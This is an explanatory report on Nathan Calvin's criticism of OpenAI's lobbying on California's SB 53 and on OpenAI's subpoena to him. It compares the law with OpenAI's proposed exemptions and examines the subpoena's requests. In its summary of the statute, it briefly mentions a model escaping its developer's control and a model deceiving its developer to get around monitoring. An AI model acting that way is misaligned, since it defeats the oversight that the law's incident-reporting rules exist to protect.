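# Nathan Calvin's criticism of OpenAI's lobbying on California's frontier AI bills

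## Who is Nathan Calvin, and what does SB 53 require of AI companies?

Nathan Calvin is an American lawyer who serves as general counsel and vice president of state affairs at Encode, a small nonprofit that campaigns for AI legislation. On October 10, 2025, he published a thread on X accusing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of trying to gut SB 53, a California AI safety bill, and of using a subpoena (a legal demand for documents) to intimidate the bill's supporters. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed the bill eleven days earlier. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, rejected Calvin's account, replying that the company "did not oppose SB53" and had offered comments to harmonize it with other standards. *OpenAI #15*, a post by the blogger thezvi that is sharply critical of the company, reprints both statements. Less than a year later, OpenAI asked California to make the law stricter, according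 to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### Calvin and Encode

Calvin has degrees in law and public policy from Stanford and, according to his biography at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, once worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee. He began working on California's AI bills at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy affiliate of a technical research group, where he was senior policy counsel in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had published a statement of intent for a bill on advanced AI and wanted outside help turning it into detailed legislation. Calvin told the 80,000 Hours podcast that August that his group worked on this with Wiener's office, alongside Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, since renamed Encode. The result was SB 1047, the stricter predecessor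 of SB 53. Calvin moved to Encode by the end of 2024.

Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15. At the time of Calvin's thread, it had three full-time employees, not counting Revanur, who was still in college (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). By the summer of 2026, Encode's website listed a team of ten. The group names several philanthropic foundations and the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, among its funders, and says it takes no money from corporations or from executives at top AI companies.

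Encode was also a formal sponsor of SB 53. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organization that helps develop the bill and campaigns for it, while its author is the legislator who carries it. The floor analysis in the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists Encode as a "co-source" of the bill, along with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Revanur, notes that Encode had also co-sponsored SB 1047.

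Calvin therefore knew the SB 53 negotiations firsthand, and he had a stake in how the public judged the companies on the other side. Encode also opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure its nonprofit, and it had filed an amicus brief (a submission from someone outside the case) backing some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

### SB 1047 and OpenAI's 2024 letter

SB 1047 would have regulated AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to adopt a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm," which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

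The bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It required outside audits and set up a state Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance and update the bill's scope. If a model killed or injured people, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offense. These figures come from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis that compares the two bills.

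OpenAI announced its opposition to SB 1047 on August 21, 2024. In OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter to the senator, copied to Newsom, Kwon endorsed the goal of developing frontier AI safely but argued that the federal government should write the rules. He wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security that federal agencies had the expertise to handle, and that states would dilute this expertise by competing for the few available specialists. He also argued that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, and that SB 1047 in particular could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Kwon supported a narrower role for states, in areas such as hiring bias, deepfakes, and the building of data centers and power plants.

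Most of this was an argument about which government should regulate frontier models, so it would have applied to almost any state bill on the subject, including one much milder than SB 1047.

Calvin had already answered the federal argument on the podcast, which he recorded two days before the date of OpenAI's letter. California had acted on data privacy and green energy when Congress stalled, he said, and anyone who waited for Congress on AI "might be waiting a very long time." He also talked about companies that call for regulation and then oppose actual bills, citing Meta head Mark Zuckerberg, who told Congress that he wanted to be regulated. Calvin said companies often mean that the government should require the rest of the industry to do what they already do, and let them certify their own compliance.

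Calvin gave Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, some credit for proposing detailed amendments, and he acknowledged that some people inside the companies sincerely trusted their own judgment on safety over a regulator's. But he said he had been fairly cynical about corporate support for regulation even before the fight over SB 1047. His suspicion of the industry therefore predates both the subpoena and what he later wrote about OpenAI. Before the subpoena, he had also argued that companies were misjudging their own interests, because if they blocked modest rules now, a catastrophe would lead to much harsher ones.

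Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, for reasons that differed from OpenAI's main one. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and so could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialized systems proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was high-risk. He disagreed with OpenAI about state action, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted," especially if Congress did nothing, provided it rested on evidence. Calvin, in a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public’s safety."

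Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts to recommend a better approach. In their final report, in June 2025, they favored transparency under the motto "trust, but verify," and Wiener based SB 53 on the report.

### What the law requires

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, mostly requires companies to disclose what they do about severe risks. It does not specify which risks are acceptable or when companies may release a model.

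AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a "frontier developer." A "large frontier developer" must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers.

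Some descriptions of the law get these tests wrong. In a statement that the Senate Rules Committee printed in September 2025, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs. The enacted law has no cost threshold. Press summaries that mention only the $500 million revenue threshold omit the computing test and the lighter duties for smaller frontier developers.

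Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk." The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

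A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks from models that it uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The state sets no minimum standard for the contents, but it requires the company to follow its own framework, which makes previously voluntary commitments enforceable.

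Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. Companies can put this information in the "system cards" that many of them already publish with new models. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

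Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule, and they are exempt from public records requests.

*Incident reports.* All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. The theft of a model or a loss of control over one counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes also counts. Deception by a model is the only category that requires no actual harm. It applies when a model deceives its own developer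 to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, frontier developers may not silence employees who work on these safety risks, or punish them for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Protected reports can go to the state attorney general, federal authorities or the employee's superiors. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates. If an employee shows in court that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

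A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about its risks, or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers also have reporting duties, but this penalty does not apply to them.

The act also contains a limited form of deemed compliance, a rule that treats a company as meeting one set of requirements because it has accepted another. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard, and breaching that standard violates the California act. The option covers only incident reporting and does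 not excuse anyone from publishing a framework or a transparency report.

Revanur, whose group sponsored the law, told Qureshi that many companies were already writing safety plans voluntarily, and she does not claim that the law's direct effect is large. For her, the main gain was that states were building the capacity to regulate AI if the federal government did not.

### From the July expansion to Calvin's thread

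SB 53 started in January 2025 as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Senator Scott Wiener added the transparency rules in July, announcing them in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The July version was tougher than the final law in several respects. According to *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Bennett, 2025), it would have required annual outside audits from 2030, protected contractors as well as employees, and made companies publish their assessments of risks from internal use. Committee amendments set the revenue threshold at $100 million.

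The September amendments dropped the audits and the protection for contractors, made the internal-use assessments confidential, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the changes to "opposition concerns" without naming the opponents. OpenAI's role in the changes became a point of dispute.

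| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 9, 2025 | Wiener announces the expansion of SB 53 into a transparency bill |
| August 2025 | OpenAI writes to Newsom about state AI rules; a sheriff's deputy serves Calvin with OpenAI's subpoena |
| September 5, 2025 | Amendments in the Assembly narrow the bill |
| September 12–13, 2025 | The Assembly passes the bill 45–7, and the Senate agrees to the amended text 29–8 |
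| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| October 10, 2025 | Calvin publishes his thread |
| January 2026 | The law takes effect |

In its August letter, OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had accepted certain federal or international commitments. The relevant federal body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models under agreements with their developers. The main international commitment is the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that makers of general-purpose AI models can follow to show that they meet the EU AI Act. According to Senator Scott Wiener's September 2025 press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, companies give their safety plans privately to a government agency under the EU act, while SB 53 requires them to publish less detailed documents.

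The letter also came during a national debate over preemption, meaning federal law overriding state law on the same subject. Around the start of July 2025, the US Senate had voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

Calvin kept most of his complaints to himself until Newsom had signed SB 53. He told Goldman that he had not wanted the bill to become a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting. He also spoke out because of a recent LinkedIn post in which Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company had "worked to improve" the bill. Calvin said this was deeply at odds with his own experience of the previous few months.

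## What did OpenAI ask Governor Newsom for, and did Calvin describe it fairly?

In an August 11, 2025 letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Newsom to let commitments that companies had made elsewhere stand in for California's rules on frontier AI (Lehane, 2025). He encouraged the state to consider frontier developers "compliant with its state requirements" if they signed "a parallel regulatory framework like the CoP" (the EU's Code of Practice) or entered "a safety-oriented agreement with a relevant US federal government agency," such as CAISI. This is a very broad form of deemed compliance, because a single signature would satisfy all the state requirements.

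The next day, OpenAI published the letter with a short post explaining it. In the post, OpenAI (2025) repeated the request but put the federal agreement first and the European code second.

In practice, the letter was about SB 53, although Lehane did not name the bill and his wording would also have covered any later California rule for frontier developers. He wrote that the Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California," and Wiener had added such requirements to SB 53 a month earlier. In October, Kwon also described OpenAI's input on SB 53 as comments for harmonization, which is the letter's main theme.

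### OpenAI's reasons

Lehane mainly argued against duplicate requirements. A company that sells a frontier model in both Europe and California might have to write a safety framework for each government and report the same incident twice, on different deadlines. In its post, OpenAI also warned that some of the 1,000 AI bills then before state legislatures could become a patchwork that slowed innovation without improving safety. Lehane argued that California could instead create a model for other states to follow. If enough of them had copied it, companies would have had something close to a national rule without waiting for Congress.

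He also argued that federal bodies can do safety testing that a state "simply cannot do," because some of it requires sensitive information and national security expertise. For example, an evaluator who does not know how a nuclear weapon works cannot tell whether a model's advice on building one is accurate. Companies submit to federal testing voluntarily, so relief from state rules would give them a reason to take part.

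Later evidence supports Lehane on federal expertise. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, reported in September 2025 that CAISI's testing had led OpenAI and Anthropic to make concrete security improvements (NIST 2025). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it models with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

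However, SB 53 does not ask California to run such tests. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique of the letter by nomadsvagabonds, agrees that the state should not test models against classified threats, but argues that it is well equipped to require public safety plans and incident reports. A company can undergo federal testing and also meet those state requirements, so federal expertise gave California a reason to encourage agreements with CAISI but little reason to give up its own disclosure rules in exchange.

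Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that large companies could more easily bear. This concern barely applied to SB 53, because a committee had already limited the bill's main duties to developers with more than $100 million in revenue. He warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation," referring to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which OpenAI blamed in its post for making housing much harder to build. The comparison is weak, because SB 53 does not require a company to get state approval before it trains or releases a model.

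Lehane's last argument was that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey US state laws and would benefit if inconsistent standards burdened their American competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry. The strength of this argument depends on how much the state rules would burden American companies, and Lehane gave no estimate.

### Calvin's wording and the letter's

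In his October thread, which thezvi reprints, Calvin wrote that OpenAI had sent Newsom a letter "trying to gut the bill" by waiving "all the requirements" for a company that does "any evaluation work with the federal government."

Calvin's "all the requirements" is a fair reading. Lehane put his request in bold, and that sentence does not limit it to state rules that overlap with the Code or with federal testing. A milder reading is possible because he also wrote about avoiding "duplication and inconsistencies" and about building the Code and federal agreements into "any compliance pathway," which could mean only that California should accept European paperwork where it covers the same ground.

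The phrase "any evaluation work" is looser than what Lehane wrote. He required an agreement with a federal agency, so a company that merely let officials try out a model would not have qualified. But he set no minimum for what the agreement had to contain. A promise to allow one test of one model would apparently have been enough, and an agreement on safety research with no testing might have been too. Calvin's paraphrase exaggerates slightly, but it conveys how little the federal route required.

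Calvin also left out the European route, so a reader of his thread would not learn that OpenAI had offered the Code as an alternative to a CAISI agreement. This matters because the Code requires much more of companies. Goldman, who interviewed Calvin for an article published the same day, described both routes. She reported a more careful version of his charge, that the provision could have significantly narrowed the law's reach and potentially exempted OpenAI and other major developers from key requirements. Still, Calvin's omission does not change the minimum a company would have had to do. Lehane joined the two routes with "or," so a developer could have ignored the Code and relied on a federal agreement alone.

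### How much of SB 53 would have been left?

A large developer could have an agreement with CAISI without having signed the Code. OpenAI had had an agreement with CAISI since August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes it as a memorandum of understanding that gives the institute access to major new models before and after release. The memorandum also provides for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks, and the institute planned to give OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements.

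*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes these memorandums as not legally binding. The institute did not share their text, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024), so any comparison with SB 53 must rely on the official descriptions.

The table compares each of SB 53's main duties with what the developer would owe under a federal agreement of this kind, or if it signed the Code instead. The Code entries follow the English text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

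| Duty under SB 53 | Federal agreement | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No known equivalent | A more demanding framework, which the EU's AI Office receives; a public summary only if necessary |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Government access to the model for testing | A detailed report to the AI Office; a public summary only if necessary |
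| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Possible testing of unreleased models | Partial: the framework covers internal use, but the full report is due when a model goes on the market |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | No known equivalent | Reports to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | No known equivalent | No general rule on public statements |
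| Protect whistleblowers | No known equivalent | Examples of good practice, but no firm duty |
| Undergo yearly outside audits from 2030 (July version of the bill only) | Testing of models, but no audit of the company's compliance | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |

If California had adopted Lehane's sentence as written, the federal agreement would have released the developer from at least the first five duties and the audits, while doing very little of what they were meant to do. The developer could still have published a safety framework voluntarily, but the attorney general could not have sued it for breaking that framework. California would have learned of a serious incident only if the developer or a federal agency chose to tell the state.

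The developer would not have needed to pass any federal test, either, because under the request, having an agreement was enough. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, so both could have claimed compliance with SB 53 from the first day without doing anything new. By May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements with CAISI, so the exemption could have covered most of the leading American developers.

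The European route would have preserved much more. In several respects, the Code is stricter than SB 53. Its computing threshold is lower, at 10^25 operations. Unlike SB 53, it also requires companies to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they put it on the market. If they are not, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again.

Companies' reports to the AI Office must also justify the decision to release the model and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Companies may redact them only where national security law requires it.

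*Incident deadlines.* The Code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model, and ten days for a death. California's limit is 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk, and applies to the theft of a model only if someone is killed or hurt. On incident reporting, Lehane had a good case that a company following the Code was already doing more than California would require.

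The Code requires less public disclosure than SB 53. Under the Code, companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, a condition SB 53 doesn't have. Wiener had built the bill around public transparency, so accepting the Code in its place would have removed the bill's central requirement, even for companies that followed the Code.

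The letter doesn't make clear whether the exemption would have covered whistleblower protections. SB 53 puts these in the state's Labor Code, apart from the rules on frameworks and reports. Lehane's phrase "state requirements" could include them, but he was writing about rules "governing frontier model safety," and a legislator drafting the exemption might have left employment law alone. If the exemption had covered them, neither route offered an adequate substitute. The EU Code of Practice mentions not retaliating against staff only as an example of a healthy risk culture, and the experts who led the drafting of that chapter named whistleblower protection as a gap in European law. California's general whistleblower law would have remained in force, but it protects employees who report violations of law, while SB 53 also protects those who report a specific and substantial danger that may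 not break any law.

### Signing a code and obeying it

Lehane's request applied when companies "sign onto" a framework. He did not write that they would also have to follow it, or that California could withdraw the exemption if they stopped. These omissions matter because a company may withdraw its signature from the Code at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025). It may also opt out of whole chapters, although it then loses the Code's help in showing compliance on those subjects. Lehane did not specify which chapters a company would have to sign.

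The timing would have created another gap of about seven months, during which a signatory could have been exempt in California while facing no fines in Europe. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but the European Commission said it would start enforcing the Code's underlying obligations with fines on August 2, 2026. It also said it would not reproach signatories for implementing the Code only partly during the first year. Models already on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

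A company that signed the Code and then ignored it would still risk penalties under the EU AI Act. The act binds every company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe, whether or not it signs the Code, and the Commission monitors whether signatories keep their commitments. But California could not have imposed penalties under the act, and would have had to depend on European regulators to protect its residents.

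Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, drew attention to the letter on September 1 and annotated it line by line. His main objection, in a thread reprinted in thezvi's *OpenAI #14*, was that Lehane treated very different things as the same. Brundage called the Code "imperfect but real regulation" and contrasted it with a voluntary agreement "to do some tests sometimes with a friendly government agency." He also noted that SB 53 is stronger than the Code on public transparency, which Lehane did not discuss. The comparison of duties supports him on both points.

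Brundage also argued that OpenAI's appeals to federal leadership were insincere because it had never set out coherent principles for federal AI legislation. This is harder to establish from the letter. Lehane had no federal safety law to point to and offered agreements with an agency instead, but a company can want a national standard without having drafted one. Brundage saw vague threats that OpenAI might slow its products or leave California. In the letter, Lehane warned that liability rules could push smaller developers out of the state, but he did not suggest that OpenAI would leave.

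The best defense of OpenAI's approach is that Lehane was writing to a governor about a general policy, not drafting a statute. He offered to discuss the idea with Newsom's staff, and legislators could have added conditions. A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, shows what those conditions might be. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, a developer that has produced a safety and security protocol can meet certain requirements by agreeing "to be bound by" the EU's safety rules or by entering a federal agreement. PPC Land reports that the federal agreement must give the agency access to the company's models for research and evaluation.

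OpenAI supported that bill. A company spokesperson said the bill focused on reducing the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. The Illinois bill fixes some of the letter's worst gaps by requiring a safety protocol and a binding commitment to the European rules. OpenAI's support shows that it could accept a tighter version of its idea in 2026, but Lehane did not propose those conditions to Newsom in 2025.

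### The clause in the enacted law

The federal-equivalence clause in the final law, SB 53, is much narrower than Lehane's request because it covers only incident reporting. A federal law, regulation or guidance document can replace the state's reporting rules only if its standards at least match California's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) presents these conditions as alternatives, but the statute requires both.

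To use this option, a developer must declare its intention to the Office of Emergency Services. The law then treats the developer as compliant with the incident-reporting section only "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard. The office decides which federal standards qualify, and must revoke its approval of any that no longer qualify.

Under Lehane's proposal, a company could have gained an exemption by signing an agreement, and the exemption would apparently have covered every duty. The enacted clause covers only one duty, and a company has to keep meeting an equivalent standard that the state has approved. Companies can't qualify by following European rules, even though the Code's deadlines for reporting incidents are often shorter than California's. An agreement like the one OpenAI signed in 2024 probably wouldn't qualify either, because an arrangement between one company and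 an agency is hard to describe as a law, regulation or guidance document, and NIST's descriptions mention no duty to report incidents.

The developer in the example would therefore still have to publish its framework and transparency reports, send California its summaries of internal risks, and protect whistleblowers. The act makes smaller allowances for rules made elsewhere. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, and a company's framework must explain how it incorporates national and international standards. The act also does not prevent a company from using much of the same material in California and Europe.

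Illinois later went further toward what OpenAI had requested when it enacted SB 315, an AI safety law, in 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the law's equivalence clause covers incident reporting, catastrophic risk and independent audits, while those in California and New York cover only incident reporting. Illinois officials must designate federal rules that qualify, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains, but California officials can choose whether to do so. Even in Illinois, a developer must meet the federal standard it has chosen, or it violates the state law.

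## Was OpenAI's subpoena to Calvin aimed at SB 53?

OpenAI asked Calvin for all his communications about SB 53, and Kwon published the wording of the request himself. People familiar with litigation disagree about whether the request was proper in a lawsuit against Elon Musk. Calvin also claims that OpenAI wanted to intimidate him, but this is an inference about its motive. The other groups that received subpoenas had all criticized OpenAI's restructuring, which suggests that SB 53 was not the company's main concern.

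### Encode's brief and the two subpoenas

Musk co-founded OpenAI, left, and later started a competing AI company. His lawsuit sought, among other things, to stop OpenAI from restructuring. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), dated December 27, supported his request for an injunction only on the restructuring. Encode argued that OpenAI's nonprofit board had a legal duty to its charitable mission, while the directors of the planned new company would have to balance the public benefit against stockholders' financial interests. In a press release, Encode (2024) quoted Calvin saying that whoever controls transformative AI should be "legally bound to prioritize safety over profits."

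In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims accusing Musk of a "relentless" campaign to take the company down, partly through attacks in the press. A judge ruled in August that Musk had to face the claims, as Malay Mail (2025) reported. OpenAI therefore had a legal reason to look for evidence that Musk was working through other people.

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August 2025, one addressed to Encode and one to Calvin personally. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's subpoena to his home on a Tuesday evening, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. SB 53 was still before the Assembly, which voted on it in September.

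In his thread, which thezvi reprints, Calvin conceded that OpenAI might have been acting in good faith if it had sent only a subpoena to Encode's office about funders and contact with Musk. But he objected that the company also sent a deputy to his home and asked for private messages with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

The San Francisco Standard reported on the subpoena in September, but Calvin held back the full story until Newsom had signed the bill because he didn't want to distract from it. Until then, thezvi had understood from press coverage that OpenAI was asking only about links to Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

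### The nine requests

Kwon answered Calvin's thread by publishing the subpoena's full list of document requests, so that people could "judge for themselves."

| Request | Documents OpenAI wanted | Limited to Musk? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any role Musk had in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 | Coordination with Musk, the Future of Life Institute, Meta or Zuckerberg on Encode's work concerning OpenAI or the lawsuit | No, but limited to those four |
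| 3 | Communications with the same four about OpenAI or the lawsuit | No, but limited to those four |
| 4 | Actual or possible donations, loans or investments from Musk | Yes |
| 5 | All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | OpenAI's governance and structure, and any change to them | No |
| 7 | SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | Any role Musk had in an open letter to OpenAI about its restructuring | Yes |
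| 9 | The February 2025 offer to buy OpenAI, or any other bid for it | No, but mainly about his offer |

Six of the nine requests concern Musk, his bid, or people and groups that OpenAI thought might be working with him. OpenAI had some basis for including Zuckerberg. According to court filings described by Fortune (2026), Musk had approached him about financing a takeover of OpenAI, but neither Zuckerberg nor Meta joined the bid.

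Requests 5, 6 and 7 apply whether or not Musk was involved. Request 5 concerns funding, which OpenAI said it was investigating, and Request 6 concerns the restructuring that Musk had sued to stop, but Request 7 has no such connection to the case. It covers "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI," "including" any about coordination with Musk. Those are only an example of what it covers, so an email between Calvin and a legislator about whistleblower protections would have qualified even if it didn't mention Musk.

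OpenAI's lawyers could have written Request 7 more narrowly, as they did with Request 8, where they asked only about Musk's involvement in the open letter. In Request 2, they had already asked about any coordination with Musk on Encode's lobbying concerning OpenAI. Request 7 therefore mostly added material about SB 53 that had nothing to do with him, which is why Calvin's argument depends on it.

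Calvin's description of the request is accurate. OpenAI did not list legislators, students or former employees by name, but Request 7 would have covered his messages with them about SB 53. Neel Nanda, a researcher at the rival lab Google DeepMind, pointed out that OpenAI was seeking private messages, some involving its own former employees, from an advocate of a whistleblower bill. In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, Field (2025) reports that Calvin wondered what the company would gain from learning how Encode had lobbied and whom it had talked to.

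### Kwon's explanation

Kwon defended the subpoena in two posts that thezvi reprints. He wrote that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit, that OpenAI was defending itself, and that Encode was one of the first outside groups to file in Musk's support. He added that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that it was odd for a safety organization to side with Musk. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI."

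Kwon said subpoenas are a routine way to gather facts and do not assign fault or carry penalties. He argued that a group that files in a lawsuit should expect one, and that Encode could simply have said so if it had no relevant documents. He denied that the subpoena was about SB 53, which he said OpenAI had not opposed.

Kwon also gave an innocent explanation for the deputy's visit. He wrote that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its usual vendor and that deputies often work part-time serving legal papers. He had heard that the server called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time, "so it should not have been a surprise." Calvin told Field he was so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night. Kwon was passing on what others had told him, and neither man published a record of the call. But the vendor explanation is plausible, since OpenAI hired a private process server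 in Oklahoma to deliver another of its subpoenas that month.

In his second post, Kwon called the word "all" in Request 7 standard language that lawyers on each side negotiate and narrow. He said critics were ignoring the hundreds of other words that showed what OpenAI was concerned about. Lawyers do often begin with broad requests, and "all" also appears in the requests limited to Musk. The problem with Request 7 is its subject. Kwon did not explain how Encode's ordinary work on a transparency bill could be evidence in the Musk case.

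A line in Kwon's first post also weakens his denial. He wrote that OpenAI had been asking for some time who was funding Encode's efforts on "both this lawsuit and SB53." By his own account, the company was interested in at least who was paying for the campaign for the bill.

OpenAI's attorney Ann O'Leary gave a similarly broad reason, saying the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held "direct equity stakes in competitors," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Futurism reports that these backers could have included Dustin Moskovitz and Pierre Omidyar, who had invested in Anthropic. OpenAI might reasonably want to know whether a competitor's investors were funding its critics, but its counterclaims were against Musk, and evidence of funding from an Anthropic investor would not obviously help prove them.

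### Was the subpoena too broad?

Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, disputed that any of this was routine. He wrote that Encode was not a party to the lawsuit and had only filed a brief on whether blocking the restructuring would serve the public interest. Nonprofits file such briefs all the time, he said, and subpoenaing them for doing so is "HIGHLY unusual." Delaware's attorney general had filed one in the same case, and Page joked that her subpoena must be on its way.

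Page accepted that OpenAI's counterclaims entitled it to some information from outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment. But such requests had to be well-founded and narrowly tailored, and he thought OpenAI's were neither. He thought there was no general legal right to find out who funds one's critics. Page disclosed that he had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups on an open letter against the restructuring, so he was not a neutral observer.

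Calvin went too far when he wrote that OpenAI could have learned who was funding Encode's effort in the Musk case by reading Encode's brief. Encode stated there that only it and its lawyers had contributed money intended to pay for the brief, but it did not say who its donors were, which is what Kwon wanted to know.

Page's best evidence against Kwon was that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the Midas Project and the campaign group Ekō had also received subpoenas. He noted that none of the three had filed a brief in the case, so Kwon's argument that Encode had inserted itself into the litigation could not apply to them.

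Kwon gave another reason for these subpoenas in his second post. He wrote that several organizations had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring, which raised questions about their funding and whether they had coordinated with him. By that reasoning, OpenAI could have subpoenaed almost anyone who campaigned against the restructuring. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, replied that most people in the AI safety community were skeptical of OpenAI's plan, so a safety group's opposition was hardly a sign of Musk's influence.

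Field reported that by October 20, at least seven nonprofits had revealed they had been subpoenaed. The others were the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI in a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder and only employee, said his group had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. He would gladly have answered a question about Musk, but OpenAI also wanted all of the group's funding sources and its documents about OpenAI's governance.

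James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, was more skeptical than Page. He told Field that it was "really hard" to see how even proof that Musk had funded the groups would be relevant to the lawsuit. He said the approach might suit litigation between huge companies but was "really oppressive" when used on nonprofits, which would face large legal bills whether they complied or fought. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay those bills.

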